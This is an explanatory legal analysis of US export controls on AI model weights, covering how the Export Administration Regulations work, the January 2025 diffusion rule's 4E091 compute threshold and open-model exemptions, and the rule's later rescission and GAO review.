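# Export controls on AI model weights and the limits of export law over publication

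## How do US export controls work?

Export controls are laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can be sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals at home. The American system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, developed around goods such as machine tools, chemicals, lasers and computer chips. Since 2025 the US government has also applied it to artificial intelligence. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models. Anthropic took them offline for everyone, according to the Harvard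 Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Weights that a developer posts openly on the internet have remained outside the system throughout.

### Weights, and what leaves the server

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training software starts with more or less random values and adjusts them using a vast amount of data until the model's outputs become useful. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how a computer multiplies and adds them, together make up the whole working model. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model. Seventy billion weights stored at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

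A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the file containing its weights, in which case everything needed to run the model leaves the server. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file private. Most people who use closed models use them as hosted models, which run on the provider's machines. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the weights, the architecture or the source code.

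"Closed" and "hosted" mean different things. Companies host open-weight models too, and closed weights can leave the developer's servers without becoming public, for instance when the developer copies them to a data center abroad or licenses them to a customer who runs them on its own hardware. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, as Rozenshtein points out, but it would affect the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

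### The statute and the agency

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Act. These are the detailed rules that exporters work from. Under the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, the government is to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary to achieve two aims. The first is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second, which is broad enough to cover a great deal, is to further US foreign policy or meet international obligations.

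Other agencies, such as the departments of Defense, State and Energy, take part in BIS's licensing decisions. In the licensing provisions of the U.S. Code, Congress urged but did not require that decisions generally come within 30 days, and it banned application fees.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, a willful violation of export controls can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require willfulness. For each violation, Commerce can impose a fine of $300,000 (the statutory figure, before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke licenses or bar the violator from exporting controlled items.

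ECRA requires unusually little procedure of BIS. Under administrative procedure law, most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before finalizing it, and a company can ask a court to set the final rule aside as arbitrary. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from both the comment requirement and this kind of court review. BIS must still offer a hearing before imposing a civil penalty and notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR. It may also invite comments, as it did for the January 2025 rule, but that rule took effect on the day of its release, four months before the comment period closed, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*. A company can still argue in court that BIS exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it has a much harder time arguing merely that BIS reasoned badly.

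### From the item to the license

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* leads an exporter through 29 steps. For a file of weights they come down to five questions:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR?
2. Does BIS list it?
3. Is the act an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer?
4. Does the destination, the recipient or the use call for a license?
5. If so, does a license exception apply?

The default favors the exporter throughout. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one.

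**Jurisdiction.** An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it. Such an item may still not need a license, as BIS cautions in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The EAR cover everything located in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and foreign-made items that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination. They exclude items that another agency exclusively controls, such as weapons under the State Department's rules. They also exclude published information and software, which is why openly released weights are not subject to the EAR.

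Jurisdiction also extends to some goods made entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself the product of such technology. The rationale is that a chip made in Asia on American-designed equipment still depends partly on US technology. BIS issued a rule of this kind for model weights in January 2025.

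Before consulting the control list, an exporter must classify the item as a commodity, software or technology, the only three categories BIS recognizes. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply other than software or technology. Software means programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate or repair an item.

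Weights don't fit comfortably into any of these categories. They are not an article in any ordinary sense, and they are not instructions, because a separate program reads the numbers and does the arithmetic. To count as technology, they must be information necessary for some item, and the obvious candidate is the model, which consists largely of the weights themselves. BIS includes "models, formulae, tables" among the forms technology can take, but it lists them alongside blueprints and engineering designs, so the drafters probably had a different kind of model in mind. BIS still classified weights as technology when it listed them in 2025, and Rozenshtein also treats them as "the actual technology item itself". That is probably the best reading, but the 2025 entry is gone and no current listing settles the question.

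The export rules that apply to model weights depend on whether the weights count as technology, source code or object code. The EAR treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that machines execute. Showing weights to a French engineer in San Francisco may therefore be an export to France if the weights are technology, but not if they are more like object code. Information that falls outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR at all, so the regulations would not apply to weights if a developer convinced a court that they are neither software nor technology.

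The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4E091, the now-withdrawn entry for AI model weights. The first digit gives one of ten categories (4 is computers), and the letter gives one of five groups (D is software and E is technology). An item that is subject to the EAR but is not on the list falls into a catch-all class called EAR99. Exporters classify their own items. They can ask BIS for a ruling, which it must give, but misclassifying an item does not excuse them from a license requirement.

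BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so uploading a file to a foreign server counts, just as mailing a disk abroad does. A reexport moves the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's end user or end use within a single foreign country.

An exclusion for encrypted data matters for companies that keep weights in data centers around the world. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the material is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed country. However, a person who hands over a decryption key, knowing that this will release the contents, needs whatever authorization handing over the contents would require.

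List-based controls, which start from the item, are one of two sources of license requirements. Each ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a table called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means that the export needs a license. EAR99 items have no ECCN, so the exporter skips the chart.

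End-use controls depend on who will receive an item and what they will use it for. They apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and cover uses such as weapons proliferation and military intelligence. Separate prohibitions cover embargoed countries and people whom BIS has barred from exports. Many end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which it infers from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. Exporters may generally rely on what a customer tells them unless they see a "red flag", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business. They must then inquire, and must not deliberately avoid learning the answer.

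BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The letter notifies the company that specified transactions now need a license, typically because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a prohibited use or user. The requirement takes effect immediately and applies regardless of what the company itself knows about the risk. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic. Rozenshtein explains them as a way to avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, but this explanation is incomplete because ECRA already exempts BIS from that procedure. A letter also lets BIS restrict one company without writing a general rule or restricting its competitors.

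**License exceptions** are standing permissions for exports that would otherwise need a license, each with its own conditions on the item, the country and the user. They mostly apply to list-based requirements. For end-use controls and embargoes, an exporter can use only the few exceptions allowed by the section that imposes the restriction. No exception overrides an order barring someone from exports. If no exception is available, the exporter can either apply for a license or not send the item.

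### One file, two customers

Suppose a US company has trained a model, kept the weights private, and found no ECCN that describes them. A manufacturer in Germany wants to run the model on its own machines, so the company plans to send it the weights.

Assuming the weights count as technology or software, they are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, unpublished, and not under another agency's exclusive control. They are classified as EAR99 because they are not on the Commerce Control List. Sending them to Germany in usable form is an export. The Country Chart does not apply to EAR99 items, Germany is not under embargo, and the company confirms that the buyer is not on a list of restricted parties and that nothing about the order looks suspicious. The company therefore needs neither a license nor a license exception. It sends the file and keeps its records for five years.

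The company then receives a request for the same file from the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, a Chinese military body. The weights are still subject to the EAR and still classified as EAR99, and sending them is still an export. But BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a license for *any* item subject to the EAR when the exporter knows that it is intended for a Chinese military-intelligence end user, and names this bureau as one. The only available license exception covers certain US government business and does not apply here. The company would have to apply for a license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

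If the German manufacturer passes the file to the same bureau, that is a reexport of a US-origin item, and the same section also applies. If the American company knew of the plan when it made the first sale, it needed a license for that sale too.

If the company did not know, and had no reason to suspect anything, the first sale was lawful. This is the weakness of relying on end-use controls for something so easy to copy. BIS could close the gap for this one customer with an is-informed letter stating that exports of the weights to the German firm carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence. The company would then need a license to send the firm even an updated version of the file, though the weights would still not be on any control list and Germany would still be a friendly destination.

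## What did the January 2025 rule control?

The sale to the German manufacturer needed no license because no ECCN described the weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one, 4E091, for the weights of the largest closed models. It was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips and how many of them each country could buy. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but they never had to because BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). 4E091 is still the only ECCN that BIS has written for model weights, so its text is the best available evidence of what such a control would cover and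 leave out.

### Counting to 10²⁶

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. A parameter is any value the model learns during training, such as a weight or bias. The definition excludes the architecture and the training code. BIS reasoned that outsiders can often find those in public documents or reverse-engineer them, whereas producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work.

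BIS explained how to count training operations in the simplest case, a single layer with N weights. Running one training example forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes another 4N, so training on D examples takes 6ND operations. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the threshold. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

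Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights on each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to measuring training compute, counts only these active weights. BIS's definition leads to the same result, since it counts the operations that training requires. A model with a trillion weights, of which 40 billion are active on each token, needs only 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the threshold.

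Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. Collecting and curating the data do not.

BIS presented the number of operations used to train a model as a reasonable proxy for what the model can do, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored models below that level all over the world and foreign suppliers already offered them. The threshold was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, so it covered no existing model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS was targeting the next generation of models, which government experts expected to make activities that threaten US security significantly easier.

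### Who would have got a license?

Exporting 4E091 weights required a license for every destination, Canada and Britain included. (BIS exempted some employees from the deemed-export version of this requirement, and it put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.)

BIS's preamble to the rule contradicts itself on how BIS would have treated applications involving model weights. On one page BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application, and on the next that it would presume approval for a list of allied destinations. Law firms have summarized the policy in two ways, both of which are fair readings of the preamble. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports a presumption of denial for every application involving weights. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on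 Advanced Computing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports a presumption of approval for the listed destinations and of denial everywhere else.

Section 742.6(b)(14), as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, presumes denial for end users that are headquartered outside the listed countries or have an ultimate parent headquartered outside them. The presumption therefore depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on where the weights are going, so Trade Compliance Resource Hub's summary is too broad and Wiley's uses the wrong test. A Brazilian company's office in Paris would have faced a presumption of denial, while an American company's office in São Paulo would not. The section sets no presumption for companies from the listed countries. The presumption of approval appears only in the preamble,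 though licensing officers would probably have followed it.

Section 742.6(b)(10) sets the review policy for chips, not model weights, even though the provision on foreign-made weights refers to it. It uses country quotas measured in chip performance, which make no sense for model weights, and it applies only to a list of items that does not include 4E091. The cross-reference is probably a drafting error. BIS wrote in the preamble that foreign-made weights would get the same review as any others.

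### License Exception AIA

Many transfers between companies from allied countries would not have needed a license application. License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), the only exception available for 4E091 weights, covered companies from the United States and 18 other places: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India were not on the list.

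Here too, where a company was headquartered mattered more than where it received the weights. A company from a listed country could receive them without a license anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. An American cloud company could have kept a controlled model in its own data center in Brazil, while a Brazilian competitor would have needed a license to receive the same weights there.

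BIS drafted the headquarters test loosely. The regulation authorizes transfers to entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" in a listed country. Read literally, the "or" allows transfers to a company headquartered in France with a Chinese parent. But in the preamble, BIS wrote that a parent headquartered outside the listed countries disqualifies a company, and section 742.6(b)(14) applies a presumption of denial to this kind of buyer. A court might have had to choose between the rule's wording and its evident purpose.

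The exception also depended on where the recipient stored the weights. The facility had to meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server core could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

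Some conditions were meant to prevent theft of the weights over the network. The weights had to sit on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. The operator had to work out how much data each interface needed to send for its legitimate purpose, and cap its output at that amount. If the cap still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only received prompts and returned answers. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which someone could extract in six months at about 130 kilobytes per second. A chatbot serving a thousand people at once can send text at roughly that rate, so this condition would have applied to most commercial services.

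BIS gave recipients until January 15, 2026 to meet the storage conditions. If the model in the earlier example had been above the threshold, the German manufacturer would have had to keep the weights in a facility that met those conditions to qualify for the exception after that date. A factory's own server room would rarely have met them. Without such a facility, the American company would have had to apply for a license to sell the model to the manufacturer, even though Germany is one of the United States' closest allies.

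### Models trained abroad

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some models that foreign companies train in their own countries, based on the chips used to train them. Under section 734.9(l), a new foreign direct product rule, foreign-made weights were subject to the EAR if they met the 4E091 definition and came from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that was itself subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced chips and servers. BIS considered the data center to be the plant and its chips and servers to be the major components.

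The rule therefore extended US jurisdiction from chips to the weights of models trained on them. For example, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology is subject to the EAR. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a model on that chip, the weights would have been subject to the EAR too, wherever they were sent next. The rule would not have covered a model trained wholly on chips outside US jurisdiction.

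A developer whose weights fell under American jurisdiction did not always need a license. A French company could have sent its weights to its own data center in Singapore under License Exception AIA if the data center met the storage conditions. The company in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American license to send its own model to a partner in India, and BIS would have presumed denial.

Fine-tuning or compressing the weights would not have removed them from the rule's control. A note to section 734.9(l) covered foreign-made models that someone had trained further or modified, and it gave fine-tuning and quantization as examples. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. BIS added that the model would still be covered if the extra training was done on uncontrolled chips. Otherwise a developer could have removed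 a model from US jurisdiction by fine-tuning it for an afternoon on a Chinese processor. The note set no limit on how much further training a model could receive and still be covered. If a company had put five times as much training into a model as its original developer, all of it on non-American hardware, the result would apparently still have been a foreign-made item under section 734.9(l).

A foreign company can also train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider. To address this, BIS added red flag 28 to its guidance for exporters. It applied when a provider rented out computing to help train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that the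 provider could otherwise aid and abet a violation.

In the preamble, BIS discussed a narrower case, in which an American subsidiary of a foreign company rents American computers. The training happens entirely inside the United States, and nothing has left the country when the provider hands over the weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* said this could be "a vast expansion of the EAR" into domestic cloud services. That seems a little strong, since a provider that asked its customer and got a credible answer could have gone ahead. BIS set stricter terms for buying chips. Buyers that used License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent the chips out to train 4E091 models for companies from outside the listed countries unless BIS authorized it.

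### The two notes on open models

BIS did not control published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Two notes to 4E091 addressed closed models that were no better than the open ones and closed models built on open ones. Note 1 depends on a number defined in Note 2, so it is easier to start with Note 2.

Note 2 exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. BIS argued that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. To calculate this threshold, one identifies the best published model using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, then works out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. The threshold may therefore differ from the number of operations that the published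 model's developer used. BIS also specified that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improve, so it could only go up.

4E091 covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so Note 2 would have no effect until an open model exceeded that figure. BIS knew of no such model in January 2025.

An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS about L, or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. If it had neither, it could ask BIS to classify its model. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency's page for the rule, covers chip quotas and data centers but gives no figure for L.

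Note 1 covered derivatives. A company can download an open model, train it further on its own data and keep the result private. Under Note 1 the result stayed uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two figures: 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". (The preamble has 2 × 10²⁵ for the fixed figure, but the control-list entry is what counts.)

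What is the 25 percent a share of? Perkins Coie describes it as a share of "total" training operations, which could mean the base model's training or the finished model's. ArentFox Schiff has it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, which is nearly right. The entry refers to Note 2, and the only number of operations defined there is L. So if a company adds x operations to any open model, Note 1 keeps the result uncontrolled as long as

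x ≤ 2.5 × 10²⁵ or x ≤ L/4, whichever limit is higher.

The fixed figure supports this reading because it is a quarter of 10²⁶, the point at which L starts to matter. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS used the base model's own training as the measure, in a condition that let approved data centers fine-tune 4E091 models. This may explain some of the confusion.

A derivative that exceeded the allowance was controlled only if the finished model also reached 10²⁶ operations in total, including those that went into the open base, and fell outside Note 2.

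Suppose the best open model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and L is also 8 × 10²⁵. A quarter of L is 2 × 10²⁵, so the allowance is the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵. If a company trains the open model for another 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps the result closed, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁶. That is over the threshold, but Note 1 still exempts the model. With 2.6 × 10²⁵ extra operations, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the extra training exceeds the allowance. Note 2 doesn't exempt the model either, because L is only 8 × 10²⁵, so the model is controlled.

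Suppose that the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that L again matches that figure. The allowance rises to 10²⁶ operations. A company can add 9 × 10²⁵ and export the result freely, though the total is 4.9 × 10²⁶. If it adds 1.1 × 10²⁶, it needs a license or an exception. A competitor that trained a closed model from scratch with 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations would also need a license or an exception, even though its model took less training than the uncontrolled derivative. The notes favored companies that built on open models over companies that started from scratch.

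The dispute over the 25 percent would seldom have changed an outcome, because Note 2 releases any closed model whose total training is below L. Suppose L is 4 × 10²⁶ operations and a company starts from a weaker open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵. The entry allows 25 percent of L, or 10²⁶ extra operations, while a rule based on the open model's own training would allow only the fixed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Under Note 2, the company could add almost 3.2 × 10²⁶ on either reading. The dispute does matter if the open model was trained with more computation than necessary. If the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations but published methods could match it with 2 × 10²⁶, a company building on it could add 5 × 10²⁵, half of what 25 percent of the model's own training would give.

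### Could a developer get around the threshold?

BIS added the operations used in fine-tuning to those of the original training. But fine-tuning can take very little compute for what it achieves. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, use another 10²⁴ to make it much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and stay below the threshold. Curating better training data could also improve a model without adding to the count.

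Operations are harder to count in reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts the weights in favor of the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts also takes computing, sometimes more than the adjustments do. BIS's definition covers the operations for "all steps" of training, which probably includes producing the attempts, but BIS did not mention them.

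BIS anticipated distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Without a special provision, a company could have put most of a controlled model's ability into a small, uncontrolled one. A technical note to 4E091 therefore covered any student for which more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model. The developer had to add to the student's total the operations spent generating that data and, if the teacher's weights were unpublished, the operations spent training the teacher.

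The student's total therefore jumps when the teacher's outputs reach ten percent of its training. Take a closed teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a student trained with 5 × 10²⁵ on ordinary text. If the developer then spends 4 × 10²⁴ operations training the student on the teacher's outputs, they make up 7 percent of its training, and the student is uncontrolled, with a total of 5.4 × 10²⁵. At 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the share is nearly 11 percent, so all of the teacher's training counts too, and the student becomes controlled, with a total of more than 5.5 × 10²⁶. A sensible developer would stop at nine percent, which may well be enough, because a student can learn a lot from a short final period of training on good examples.

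The word "unpublished" left a bigger gap, because the technical note no longer applied to the teacher model's outputs if the developer posted them online for anyone to use. The student model could then train entirely on those outputs.

The rule mostly did not reach distillation abroad. BIS put no new restriction on access over the internet, so a foreign company could query a hosted American model, train a student model on the answers at home and get weights that nobody had exported. The student could fall under 4E091 only if the company had trained it on chips subject to the EAR, and even then the company needed a license only to send the weights abroad or transfer them to someone else. BIS would also have had to find out that the teacher model's operations counted toward the student's total.

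4E091 did not count computation at run time. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it works through a long chain of reasoning, or produces many answers and picks the best. This computation happens after training, so two models with the same training total had the same status under 4E091 even if one was designed to run for an hour on a problem and the other for a second. The rest of the rule partly addressed this by separately restricting advanced chips. Running a model this way on a large scale takes many of those chips, but a small group with a few difficult questions does not need many.

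### What the floating threshold would have released by late 2026

BIS described Note 2 as releasing closed models "less powerful than" the best open one from control. But the note as written compares training operations, and the two tests can give different results when developers differ in skill. Suppose L, the threshold set by open models, is 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is released from control even if better, secret methods made it more powerful than any open model. An older closed model trained inefficiently with 3 × 10²⁶ operations stays controlled even if a better model is free to download.

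By October 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. How much Note 2 would have released then depends on L, which can be estimated in at least two reasonable ways.

The simpler way is to extrapolate from the growth in training scale. Perkins Coie's comparison implies that the largest models of January 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. BIS expected developers to keep increasing the scale by "several multiples each year". If that means tripling each year, the largest closed models would have reached about 4 × 10²⁶ by December 2026, and an open model six and a half months behind on the same curve would have reached about 2.2 × 10²⁶. With L at that level, Note 2 would have removed controls from closed models made before roughly late May 2026 and kept them on about half a year's worth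 of newer ones. It would have removed controls from more models whenever an open developer anywhere in the world narrowed the gap. This assumes that the lag in cyber capabilities holds for benchmarks in general and that capability follows training operations fairly closely, which is doubtful.

The other way to estimate L is to start from the compute needed to train an open model. Training a mixture of experts with 100 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the best open model of late 2026 was about that size, and its developer had published the method, L could have been far below 10²⁶. Note 2 would then have released no models from control. American companies would have needed a license or an exception to export closed models that were no better than an open model anyone could download for free, which BIS wrote the note to prevent.

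Distillation could have moved L in the other direction. If the best open model had been trained largely on a closed model's outputs, and no published method could match it without such outputs, BIS's counting rule would have added the closed model's training compute to L. L would then have exceeded the closed model's own total, and Note 2 would have released that model from control.

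## Why was the rule never enforced, and what replaced it?

No exporter ever had to calculate L, because BIS abandoned the diffusion rule two days before companies had to start complying with it. The Biden administration had published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office, and had given exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for eighteen months after the announcement.

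### Complaints about chips and complaints about weights

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons for the rescission: the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The announcement does not mention model weights.

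Both reasons apply most clearly to the chip quotas. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had called the rule a "sweeping overreach" in January, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and other companies argued the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine US leadership in technology. Nvidia had an interest in opposing the quotas, which would have limited what it could sell to most of the world. Other critics worried about customers' trust. MeriTalk quotes a speaker who asked members of Congress how a country could rely on suppliers for critical infrastructure without confidence that they could deliver.

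US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By BIS's account, they objected that the rule ranked friendly countries such as Poland and Israel below France and Japan. The law firm Steptoe suggested in 2025 that countries left off the favored list might now negotiate better access to chips in trade talks.

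Steptoe reports that several prominent American AI and technology firms criticized the rule for holding back US business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Supporters praised its limits on the spread of cutting-edge AI to US adversaries, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). On July 31, 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to reinstate only the provisions meant to discourage companies from moving critical AI infrastructure abroad and to prevent misuse of exported technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

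Much of this disagreement was about countries that were neither close allies nor under embargo. Critics expected American companies to lose business if chip sales there were limited, while defenders thought that without limits some of the chips would end up serving China. The Trump administration later moved partway toward the defenders' position. Since November 2026, BIS has required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. It exempted chips for companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting, so the requirement does little about the offshoring that worried Warren and Rounds.

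Weights played a much smaller part in the argument, probably because 4E091 covered no model that existed when BIS wrote it. ArentFox Schiff had worried about the effect on domestic cloud services. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, objects to the idea of policing "mathematical weights stored on servers across the globe" and argues that it drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American hardware suppliers. He names no government that did this, but there was an incentive to do so, because section 734.9(l) let a foreign developer keep its models out of US jurisdiction by training them on chips that were themselves outside it. A control on weights could therefore have cost American chip makers some sales, even without a quota.

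The complaint about second-tier status also applied to weights, at least in principle, because the rule used the same list of countries to determine who could receive weights under License Exception AIA and who could buy chips freely.

### Eighteen months in the code

Rescinding a regulation normally takes another regulation, but BIS had issued only a press release. In the web version, BIS "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF it "initiated" one. The Commerce Department later relied on the PDF's wording, explaining that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the code until it finished.

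BIS could have rescinded the rule much sooner. ECRA exempts it from the usual comment period, and when it did rescind the rule, it gave no prior notice and made the change effective on publication. BIS probably lacked an agreed replacement. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule, which left open whether some of it would survive. On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations announced that it had received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In mid-May the diffusion rule was still in the code.

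Meanwhile, Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 required the agency that issued it to send it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it could take effect. Congress could then vote to disapprove it, subject to the president's veto.

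Commerce replied that the press release was not a final action and only told the public how the department would use its discretion. GAO accepted half of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a decision dated May 12, 2026. It agreed that the planned rescission was not final, because Commerce had not yet carried out the rulemaking. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was final, because Commerce was not consulting anyone about it or treating it as a draft. Commerce had cited a court test for finality, but GAO considered it irrelevant because it concerns when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a rule.

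GAO also rejected the argument that the instruction was an internal matter. An agency may decide which cases to pursue, but Commerce had suspended the licensing and reporting requirements for everyone. Commerce had also claimed that the market and outside parties would benefit greatly, which GAO took as confirmation that the effects were not internal, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

GAO concluded that the instruction was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, and that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". The decision gave exporters more reason to worry, but it did not change what BIS did, because GAO has no power to make an agency enforce its regulations.

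### What could a cautious exporter rely on?

In 2025 the law firm Baker McKenzie said that, for compliance purposes, the regulations appeared to be back where they were before January 2025. For chips, that meant the older controls aimed at China and other countries of concern, which BIS still intended to enforce. Model weights had not been controlled before, and the firm described 4E091 as "effectively" removed.

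This was a sensible reading of what BIS would do, but a company also had to consider what a later administration might do. Suppose an American developer sent the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations to a Brazilian company in March 2026. Suppose also that no open model had raised L far enough to free the closed model from control. The regulations required the developer to get a license, and BIS would have presumed denial. Under Kessler's instruction, nobody would pursue the violation. But Pillsbury pointed out that the limitation period for export violations is five years, so the government could have brought a case until March 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term.

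The developer would have had a good defense. It had relied on a public statement by the agency that wrote the rule, and a court would probably be reluctant to punish it for that. Still, a license would have been more reassuring, particularly for a company whose investors or lenders ask about legal risks.

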